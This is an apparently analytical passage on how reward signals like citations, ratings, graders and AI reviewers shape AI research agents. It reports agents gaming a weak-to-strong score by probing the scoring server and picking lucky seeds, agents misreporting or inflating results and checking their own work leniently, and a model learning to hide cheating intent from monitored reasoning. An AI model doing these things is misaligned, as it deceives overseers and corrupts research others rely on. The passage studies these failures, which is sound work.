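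The gap between 88.5 and 51.6 percent on peer review probably has two causes. Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of review scores, which typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale, whereas Xin and colleagues accepted differences as small as half a point. The judge had also trained on abstracts, which usually mention results, and may have relied on those results. A reward model has to distinguish between several attempts by the same generator at the same task, which are probably more alike than the best and worst submissions to a conference. The harder test therefore seems closer to how a developer would use the judge.

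The judge agreed with human experts on only 20 percent of 50 pairs that each compared a human idea with one written by a language model. General-purpose reward models had a similar problem on these pairs, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a strong bias towards machine-written text. A generator could exploit such a bias through reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure.

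Xin and colleagues then trained their own reward model on a mixture of citations, reviews and artificially constructed comparisons. The better of its two versions reached 72.4 percent on the citation pairs, 67.8 percent on the review pairs and 98 percent on the pairs of human and machine ideas. Mixing sources evidently corrects for each one's quirks, but it can't correct for a preference that reviewers and citing authors share.

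A reward model can also influence research without being used to train the generator. Xin and colleagues had language models propose seven ideas on each of 60 topics and used their reward model to select the best. Human experts preferred its choice to one made by another language model, GLM-5.2, in about 69 percent of the cases where they had a preference, though the result was at the edge of statistical significance. Because the selector applies the preference for citable ideas, an operator can remove that preference by changing the selector, without retraining the generator.

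Citations may also become a worse record of human opinion as AI systems write more of the literature. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose papers to cite from candidates with invented author names, shuffled years and hidden citation counts. Eleven models from three organisations concentrated their citations on much the same papers and repeatedly passed over others, while human experts showed no comparable pattern. A judge trained on citations from a literature partly written by such models would learn the models' preferences as well as those of scientists.

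### Ratings by working scientists

Asking scientists to rate ideas avoids some of these problems, because a rating doesn't depend on early momentum and scientists can rate unpublished ideas. The largest collection of such ratings comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the survey in which senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI-generated hypotheses.

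The survey began with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and the relevant background, but left out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed their own. Each participating author rated five of these proposals about their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue them. 6,749 scientists participated, and 25,139 sets of ratings remained after careless responses were removed.

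Scientists were more willing to pursue a hypothesis the more it resembled the one in their own paper. They also rated such hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. They might be attached to their own work, but they had usually spent months on the problem and may have settled on their hypothesis because it was the most plausible. The survey can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model trained on scientists' willingness to pursue ideas would learn to propose variations on what they already believe.

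When deciding what to pursue, survey respondents gave an idea's probability of being true well over twice as much weight as either its novelty or its feasibility. This makes sense for someone who needs a result before a grant runs out, and the survey's designers suggest that the preference was strongest in biology and medicine because of the cost of failed experiments. An AI researcher trained on these choices would learn the same caution, even if it could run experiments cheaply and had no grant to renew.

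The designers trained a reward model on the survey's ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, but not willingness. Familiar hypotheses scored higher on two of these three qualities and lower on the third, so whether the reward would favour or disfavour familiar ideas depends on how a developer weights them. The reward model probably wouldn't pass on any of the senior scientists' reluctance. That reluctance didn't appear in their ratings of the three qualities, and the model learned from comparisons between hypotheses rated by the same person, so a general dislike of AI ideas would cancel out.

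In biology, the reward model was 69 percent accurate at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability. Leading general-purpose reward models scored close to 50 percent, the same as guessing. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed 61 percent of the time about which of two submissions was better, although they were judging whole papers. The survey's designers warn that the model reflects current taste and will need updating as fields change.

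The survey also found that models rarely propose substantive null hypotheses, a bias that ratings did not produce. A substantive null hypothesis predicts that an effect people expect is absent, for example that a widely used treatment does nothing. Testing such hypotheses is one way for a field to find out that its framework is wrong. Human authors proposed them in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where human authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

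The most likely explanation is that scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the models' training data. Models trained only to predict text did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than the finished versions, which suggests that later training on human preferences isn't the main cause. If this explanation is right, human career incentives have already reached the models through imitation. Scientists leave null results unpublished because they bring little credit, and models trained on the published record learn that scientists rarely expect to find no effect.

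Averaging a community's judgements also hides disagreement. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals. The researchers sometimes preferred opposite proposals in the same pair, especially when each was better on a different criterion. A reward model trained on the majority view would give every AI researcher the same answer in these cases. This training would remove the few stubborn members that a field can benefit from. Fan and colleagues instead adapt a shared model to each researcher using 15 comparisons. This preserves the variety, but it also gives the AI system any attachments that researcher has.

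### Learning from journal rankings

Journals can also provide training data, because a field's ranking of its journals records what its editors and reviewers have accepted. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that this is a better signal than citations. Citations build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the author's connections, whereas an acceptance is a decision about the work itself at the time.

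Gong and colleagues sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without methods, results, authors or journal. They then trained models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Accuracy for the best model in each field ranged from 55 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same pitches, and their majority vote was right 41.6 percent of the time, excluding ties. The best trained model scored 59.2 percent.

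The models beat the experts at predicting which tier of journal had published an article. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a stand-in for quality, but predicting it isn't the same as recognising good research. If a field's leading journals have long preferred one theoretical approach, a model that predicts their decisions accurately will rate papers using that approach higher. Gong and colleagues propose using the models to sort submissions for human reviewers. If a developer used one as a training reward instead, it would discourage work that leading journals would have turned away.

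Such a model also goes out of date. Gong and colleagues trained a version for management research on articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The older model still did better than the experts, so the journals' preferences had been fairly stable. But the field underwent only ordinary change in this period, and an old reward model would presumably do worse after a paradigm shift. Retraining would help only once the journals had started to accept the new work.

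### Rewards that do not depend on reputation

Some rewards depend on the work rather than on anyone's opinion of it, and the clearest example is the machine-checked proof. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program accepts a correct proof whether it contradicts a famous mathematician or confirms a popular conjecture. But this check does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so a developer who wants a model to choose its own problems may still turn to human opinion.

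Developers can also reward a model for experimental outcomes, such as predicting a protein's structure correctly, designing a faster algorithm, or forecasting next week's weather. But someone has to decide in advance what to measure, and that choice usually belongs to an existing framework. In the 1880s, a reward for measuring the Earth's motion through the ether would have depended on careful experiments, but it would have given no credit for suggesting that there was no ether. A fixed measure can also reward narrow progress. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that what AI systems discover while improving a benchmark score tends not to generalise.

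Falck and colleagues rewarded replication instead. They took 100 well-known papers in machine learning and its scientific applications, and created 310 tasks by removing one figure at a time. In each task, an AI agent had an hour and part of a graphics processor to rerun the experiment, usually at a smaller scale, and produce the missing figure. They used 242 of the tasks to train an agent called Faraday, which plans the experiments and leaves the programming to a much larger model, GPT-5.5.

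Another AI agent, also running on GPT-5.5, graded each attempt. The grader could see the original figure, inspect the code and rerun it. It scored the attempt from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: how closely the new figure matched the original, how well the results supported the paper's claim, whether the code implemented the experiment, how well the agent being graded used its time and computing power, and whether that agent behaved honestly. The reward was the average of the five scores.

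Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the training tasks, and on 60 percent of tasks from papers in scientific fields it hadn't trained on. It also seemed to take fewer shortcuts. In one task, a small network failed to learn the pattern the paper described, and the programming model started to set the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 working alone steered the network towards the expected result and then chose a favourable point in training to report.

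The grades are open to question because they matched human judgement only loosely. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the grader's agreement with human experts was 0.19. But the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.30, so there may not be a much better standard to match. Experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of the 41 comparisons where the grader rated it clearly better.

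Replication also depends on reputation more than it appears to. Two of the five criteria compare the attempt with the published result, so an agent that runs the experiment correctly and gets a different answer could lose marks. Each criterion is worth a fifth of the total, so an honest failure to replicate that earned half marks for supporting the claim would lose a tenth of the total. Small differences can matter because training compares eight attempts at the same task. The grading instructions reduce the problem. One sample gives full marks for the claim to an agent that reproduces most of it and clearly reports what failed.

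Falck and colleagues also say that Faraday's failures are no sign of fundamental problems with the original research. That is reasonable when the agent has only an hour, and well-known papers are probably more reliable than most. But it means that the published result nearly always counts as the right answer in training. An agent could learn to keep adjusting an experiment until it agrees with the literature, which is harmful when the literature is wrong. Training would be less one-sided if it included papers that other laboratories have tried and failed to replicate, and rewarded the agent for reporting those failures.

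Falck and colleagues came close to testing this when they changed the original claim in ten of the tasks, usually by reversing it. One altered paper claimed that a standard correction in a training algorithm was unnecessary, when the real paper had found that it mattered. Another ten tasks kept the claim but changed the data, and the grader preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. An agent could have earned a high grade on a reversed claim by honestly reporting that it failed to confirm the claim or by skewing the experiment to support it, and the average grades don't distinguish the two.

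The availability of such rewards differs a lot between kinds of research.

| Kind of research | Reward that doesn't depend on reputation | What it leaves to human opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal statements | A program accepts or rejects the proof | Which theorems are worth proving |
| Algorithms and software | Tests, speed and memory use | Whether the task matters outside the test |
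| Machine learning | Performance on new data, and reruns of published experiments | Which benchmarks to use |
| Protein structure, materials and weather forecasting | Agreement with later measurements | Whether a good prediction also explains anything |
| Laboratory biology and medicine | Results of new experiments, which are often slow and expensive | Which few of the possible experiments to run |
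| Most social science and history | Occasional predictions that someone can check | Most judgements of quality |

In any of these fields, it is hard to reward an AI for choosing well between broad theories, because rival frameworks often disagree about which measurements matter and the results that settle the question may take decades to arrive. A developer who wants one system to handle the whole research process may therefore reward its experiments based on checkable results and its choice of questions based on citations or ratings. Such an AI researcher might report its findings honestly and still spend nearly all its time on topics the field already admires.

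## Scores, reviewers and the reporting of results

Citations and ratings can steer what an AI researcher studies, and benchmark scores and reviewers' verdicts can also influence what it reports. Human scientists call this pressure "publish or perish". They need publications to keep their jobs, and journals prefer positive results. An AI researcher has no job to lose, but it could also come to select, frame or inflate its results if its developer keeps whichever version scores best.

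### How standards fall without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation in which every scientist is honest and standards fall anyway. It contains 100 laboratories. Each has a power, W, which is the probability that it detects an effect that exists, and an effort, e, between 1 and 100, which measures the rigour of its methods. The probability that it reports an effect that doesn't exist is its false-positive rate:

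α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort therefore means fewer false positives but takes more time. In each period, a laboratory with effort e starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only when they are positive.

The laboratories begin with W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Each gets positive results in 12.5 percent of its studies and publishes about 0.08 papers per period. If a laboratory's effort drops to 15, its false-positive rate rises to 20 percent, and 26 percent of its studies come out positive. It also works faster, so it publishes about 0.2 papers per period, two and a half times as many. The share of its published findings that are false rises from 36 to 69 percent.

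In Smaldino and McElreath's model, an old laboratory closes in each period, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a strong publication record, with small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more, so more newcomers copy them, and effort falls across the population. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication took away 100 times the credit that the original laboratory had gained from the finding. Smaldino and McElreath later corrected a coding error in some of the replication runs, and the correction did not change their conclusions.

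Urging real scientists to do better seems to have achieved little. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and that chance did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples.

Selection could be much faster among AI researchers than among human ones. Human researchers' methods spread over years, as students leave to found their own laboratories, whereas a developer can run a thousand versions of an agent and keep the best by the end of the week. Checking takes an agent time too, so agents face the same trade-off between rigour and output. But standards fall in the simulation because effort isn't visible to journals, and the same process will raise standards if a grader can tell careful work from careless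 work.

### The best of twenty analyses

Selection can also distort a single project. By convention, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if data with no real effect would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. Suppose an agent looks for an effect that doesn't exist, tries 20 independent analyses, and reports only the best. Each analysis has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing, so the probability that at least one looks significant is

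1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If an AI agent runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 percent. A reader who sees only the reported analysis will think the risk was 5 percent. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers the 64 percent figure, but agents can easily run far more than 20.

Benchmark scores inflate in the same way. Suppose an agent trains a model 20 times, changing only the random seed (the arbitrary number that sets the starting point), and the scores have a standard deviation of one point. The best run will typically beat the average by nearly two points, even though every run used the same method.

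P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives the desired answer, and language models create new opportunities for it. Social scientists now use these models to label large collections of text, then test whether the labels differ between groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how easily a researcher could exploit the choice of model and prompt. In 94.4 percent of cases where no true difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7 percent.

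Rerunning the analysis wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that the reported model and prompt may well give the same answer again, since the researcher chose them for that answer. It proposes that researchers commit to an analysis in advance and run it on the next model to be released, because nobody has had a chance to try that model.

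Agents seem to refuse to p-hack when asked outright, but they may drift into it when each step has a respectable justification. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both models refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. However, when Miao and colleagues gave agents a belief about immigration, the agents slanted their analyses despite an instruction to be rigorous.

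### What research agents report about their own work

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this kind of selection in two open-source systems that automate the whole research process, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training.

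Both systems generate several candidate projects and use a language model to choose which one to pursue. Luo and colleagues gave this selector five candidates with their scores on training, validation and test data. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to save the test data for one final measurement, because a test score is no longer fair once someone has used it to choose a method. In the control condition, the same candidate scored best on all three. In the other condition, the experimenters reversed the test scores and changed nothing else.

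In the control condition, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate in 82 percent of 200 trials and never picked the bottom one. With the test scores reversed, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score, 49 percent of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking that candidate rose from 1 to 10 percent. A test score is evidence about a method, so it is reasonable to consider it. The error is reporting the score used for selection as if it were a fresh measurement, as when a paper reports the best of 20 seeds that way.

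Luo and colleagues found less evidence of other kinds of cheating. Neither system trained on the test data or seemed to pick metrics that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory usually just took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, but The AI Scientist v2 took 47 percent of its datasets from the easiest group when it could see the best existing scores, compared with 18 percent when it couldn't.

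Both systems sometimes used a fraction of the data, or made up new data, without mentioning it in the paper. In one case the experimenters had deliberately mislabelled 20 percent of the test items, which limits honest accuracy to about 80 percent, but two runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy.

More capable agents also misreport their work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nine of the best agents available in August 2026. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to published or recent papers and set conditions that each study had to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and had no time limit.

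None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's records, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Blatant fabrication was rare, with only two submissions presenting numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

A paper failed the integrity check if it failed a single item, so the total makes the typical submission look worse than it was. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed, and 13 would have passed if the check had required only 90 percent of the items. But six of the nine agents had no papers that passed under either rule.

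To find out what had gone wrong, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for completion against the schedule instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned experiments were missing. In 21 cases, the agent had narrowed the task without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. In 34, it had noticed a shortfall and disclosed it instead of trying to fix it.

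These results do not establish that a score or a verdict caused the misreporting, because nobody varied what the agents stood to gain. Carelessness could also explain much of it. Random errors would sometimes make finished work look unfinished, but the integrity check may have missed these because it mainly covered errors that make a paper seem better than it is. A test of incentives would give the same agents the same projects, and tell some that a grader would read only the paper and others that the grader would also rerun the code.

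Human papers have errors too. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85 percent of published claims in journals that require authors to share data and code, and 72 percent of significant estimates passed further checks. Comparing these papers with the agents' papers gives people an advantage, because the human papers had already passed peer review and the agents' had not.

### Nine agents and one score

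An experiment at Anthropic in 2026 provides the clearest evidence of agents gaming a research score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

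score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its performance when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that gets 75 percent right scores 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

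The agents found many ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one.

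The agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction for one test item and resubmit, and if the score went up, the new prediction was right. The experimenters had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched some of them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

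Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the experimenters caught the hacks and disqualified those entries. Lucky seeds are harder to disqualify, because trying several seeds is ordinary practice and the fault lies only in trying too many. Performance on new problems is therefore a better guide to how much the agents achieved. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the best human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. One of the leading methods brought no significant improvement when the experimenters tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, though Anthropic suspects that the trial was too simple.

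A follow-up published in August 2026 was more encouraging. The agents worked on ten faults in AI models that Anthropic considered plausible safety concerns, such as giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The best methods improved models' behavior in a separate audit and also worked on larger models. Agents trying to raise a score can evidently produce real discoveries as well as tricks, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

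### AI reviewers

Much research has no score of this kind, so a developer might use an AI reviewer's verdict instead. The Agents4Science conference, held in October 2025, tried AI systems as both authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models rated 253 papers from 1 to 6 under identical instructions. GPT-5's ratings averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23.

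Human experts reviewed the 79 papers with the highest AI scores. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73, more than half of the available range. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it showed only the positive results. An agent trained to get high scores from Gemini would learn that it could safely leave out negative results.

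The AI reviewers caught real mistakes, including an abstract that contradicted the paper's findings. However, a separate automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the papers. Another check found two papers containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

Several experiments have found that AI reviewers favour prestigious authors. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review ten recent papers from a leading journal thousands of times each, attributing them to invented authors at one of four real universities. The text stayed the same, but in every field papers scored lower when attributed to two little-known state universities than when attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correction.

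GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models that found a similar preference for highly ranked institutions. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites further studies in which AI reviewers favoured prominent authors and long publication records. Hiding names may not solve the problem, because GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers even after the experimenters had removed the names. It stopped only when they reworded the titles and abstracts.

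Howell and colleagues also mention evidence that AI reviewers give papers lower scores for disclosing limitations. This bias could be worse for an AI researcher than the preference for prestige, because an agent that can't gain a prestigious affiliation can still easily delete the paragraph about what went wrong. Human co-authors at Agents4Science complained that their models overstated weak findings, although nobody has traced this to reviewers' preferences.

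There is less evidence on whether AI reviewers favour text from their own model. At Agents4Science, GPT models helped write 62.5 percent of the accepted papers, yet GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer, though it might still have been less harsh on GPT's papers than on others. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. To measure any favouritism, several models would have to judge one another's papers, with human ratings of the same papers for comparison.

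### Checkable results and persuasive arguments

These biases do more damage when nobody can later find out that a verdict was wrong. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, evaluators check whether a clear measure improved. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good, but further experiments and mathematical proof settle many disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, they can only think about the argument and discuss it.

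Research can be highly original without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. He doesn't count relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions.

An agent can cheat on a numerical score, or, if it is judged only by an evaluator's opinion, write what suits the evaluator's existing views, which Carlsmith calls sycophancy. Cheating on a score is easier to discover because new data will often expose it, whereas a persuasive argument for a false conclusion may never be tested in this way. But new data will only expose a shortcut if they lack the pattern it relies on. Some of the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues found also worked on the harder test questions they had set aside, because those questions shared the same pattern.

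Reviewers often judge research by how persuasive it is, even when it can be checked, because checking takes time. Most read a paper without rerunning its experiments. For this reason, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers judge agents' attempts at the same questions, after spending months on those questions themselves. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Reviewers who had not worked on the questions might have been easier to convince.

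Persuasive but wrong conclusions could be especially dangerous in AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents with no intention of deceiving anyone could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new system is safe. Many of the judgements involved have no clear criteria, and human evaluators tend to make systematic errors in them.

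More evidence might not help much, because research agents often share the same weights, methods and assumptions and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, if their errors are independent, but it is still 20 percent if they always make the same mistakes.

Carlsmith is more optimistic and thinks that agents could first do the checkable work of improving evaluation. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. This could work well for errors that someone knows how to plant. It is less clear that it would reveal a blind spot that evaluators and agents share, which is the problem in a field with a failing paradigm.

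### Redesigning scores and auditing logs

Developers can reply that this is much easier to fix for AI researchers than for people. Smaldino and McElreath conclude that better science needs changes in institutions, which are slow to arrive. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* examines reforms including wider publication of negative results. Registered reports encourage this because the journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. An operator could impose an equivalent rule on every agent overnight.

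Some of the problems have simple technical solutions. Hiding test scores from the selector would remove the bias that Luo and colleagues found. Readers seldom know how many analyses a human scientist tried, but complete logs of an agent's work would let them correct for repeated attempts. If an agent ran 20 independent tests, for example, readers could require a result to reach the 0.25 percent significance level instead of the 5 percent level. The chance of at least one false positive would then be 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or just under 5 percent.

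Honest reporting also seems to improve with training, or at least from one model to the next. In *Into the Unknown*, none of Claude Opus 5's papers passed the integrity check, while four of Claude Opus 5.5's did. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed, as did 11 of GPT-6 Astra's, although GPT-6 Astra was judging its own work. By contrast, statistical power in the human behavioural sciences did not improve in half a century.

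Audits have worked less well so far. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a set of papers, half of which had a known fault. It was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time, catching 78 percent of the faulty papers but wrongly flagging 30 percent of the sound ones.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common faults are. If one paper in ten is faulty, an audit of 1,000 papers would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270, so most flags would be wrong. If faults are as common as in *Into the Unknown*, more than nine in ten flags would be correct. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

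A more serious problem is that agents can game the audit too. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. A developer who rewards agents for clean logs could similarly end up with agents that hide misconduct from the logs.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some audits out of training and using them only to measure the result. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents' discoveries on datasets that the agents have never been able to score themselves against. If the developer releases only the models that pass, there is still some selection, but it acts on a handful of finished models, whereas a training reward acts on every attempt a model makes.

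## Habits fixed in training, and whether new models bring fresh starts

Training leaves an AI researcher with something similar to a human scientist's investment in skills, although it has no years of practice to lose by switching methods. A model is most likely to use the methods, tools and framings that were common in its training text. These habits are in the weights, so every copy of the model starts every task with them.

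A model that reads about a new method only partly overcomes these habits, because its weights still determine how it responds to its context. Suppose the training text contained ten thousand examples of an old software library (a package of ready-made code) and fifty of its replacement. A model told to use the replacement will usually do so at first. Hours later, after thousands of lines of code and error messages, it may well go back to the old library.

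### Old tools despite new instructions

Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw this happen repeatedly in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They built a pipeline of six AI agents, used the coding agent Claude Code to run the experiments, and tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers. Three attempts failed, and the Agents4Science conference accepted the paper from the fourth.

Trehan and Chopra call one recurring problem a bias towards training data. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service, even though it had the current documentation and explicit instructions. When told to search for the latest version of a library, it skipped the search and installed an old one. They tried supplying the documentation only at the stage where the agent needed it, but after an error, the agent would often attribute the error to the library and return to the version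 it had learned in training.

The agent also abandoned unfamiliar designs when it ran into problems. One project was meant to test a combination of two recent techniques, but when training ran into time limits, the agent substituted a simpler standard method, so the project no longer tested its original idea. Trehan and Chopra observed these failures in only four projects, with models from 2025, and did not count them, so their work doesn't show how common the failures are.

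For *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues gave eight models, all now superseded, 525 programming tasks. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. To handle tables of data, they used pandas, released in 2010, in 58 percent of tasks. They never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 whose popularity was growing twice as fast.

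The models also wrote code for five projects where Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When Twist and colleagues asked the same models which language would be best, the top recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40. The models could name a better language and still not use it, which suggests that giving them more to read would not be enough to change their habits.

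Coding agents may use a wider range of libraries than models that answer a single prompt. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 agent contributions to software projects and found a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. But the agents added a new library in only 1.3 percent of contributions, so much of that diversity probably came from the people who set up the projects.

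A habit of this kind can cause paradigm inertia, just as a scientist's skill with old methods can, but it isn't an incentive. As far as anyone has shown, it doesn't depend on what the model stands to gain and doesn't protect the model's earlier work, so it would fail both the stake test and the protection test.

### What switching costs an AI researcher

For an AI researcher that starts afresh, no reputation is at stake (L = 0), and the break-even in the switching condition becomes

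T = br/(b − a)

With the earlier hourly outputs of a = 10 and b = 14, this threshold is 3.5r. If learning a new method takes an hour of reading and practice, switching produces more output whenever more than 3.5 hours of work remain. People who argue that AI researchers would be free of career pressures have this sort of case in mind.

But many new approaches require work beyond reading, such as collecting new data, writing new software, or building benchmarks that can detect their advantages. If an agent had to spend 700 hours on this work, switching would be worthwhile only with more than 2,450 hours of work ahead.

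If a hundred agents split the 700 hours evenly, each would spend seven, and the break-even would drop to 24.5 hours. Human scientists share data and software too, but each still has to learn how to use them, which copies of a model can do almost immediately. However, an agent with a two-day project has no reason to spend weeks building tools for the others, so someone who looks beyond the single project, most likely the operator, has to decide to have them built.

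Habits in the weights probably also lower b at first, because a model is likely to make more mistakes with a method that was rare in its training data. If b is 11 instead of 14, the break-even rises from 3.5r to 11r. Further training can remove this handicap for every copy at once, but it requires good examples of the method in use, which are scarce while the method is new.

Examples of failure are even scarcer. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by Paul Erdős and remarked that models are often "overly confident in the power of existing methods". This didn't surprise Sawhney and Sellke, because mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious strategy doesn't work.

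*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* makes the same complaint about laboratory science, and cites a 2016 experiment that suggests a remedy. Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make new crystals, and it chose better conditions for the next attempts than experienced chemists did. AI researchers could easily supply such records, since their logs include every failed attempt.

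### Famous papers

Models also favour papers that are already widely cited. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences, hid each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement with real references. The models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those cited in the original sentences. The difference was largest where the citation supported a claim.

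The models' citations were also less critical. In the original papers, 19 percent of citations disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the authors' own, compared with 10.7 to 17.2 percent in the models' versions. The work the models cited critically was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work people cited critically. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left the tone essentially unchanged. A new theory usually has few citations and needs people to criticise the old one, so both tendencies would work against it.

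Between 7 and 10 percent of the human citations went to the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6 percent of the models' citations. This difference doesn't show that models lack the career-serving habits of human authors, because the prompts didn't include the authors' names and the models could hardly have favoured them or their collaborators.

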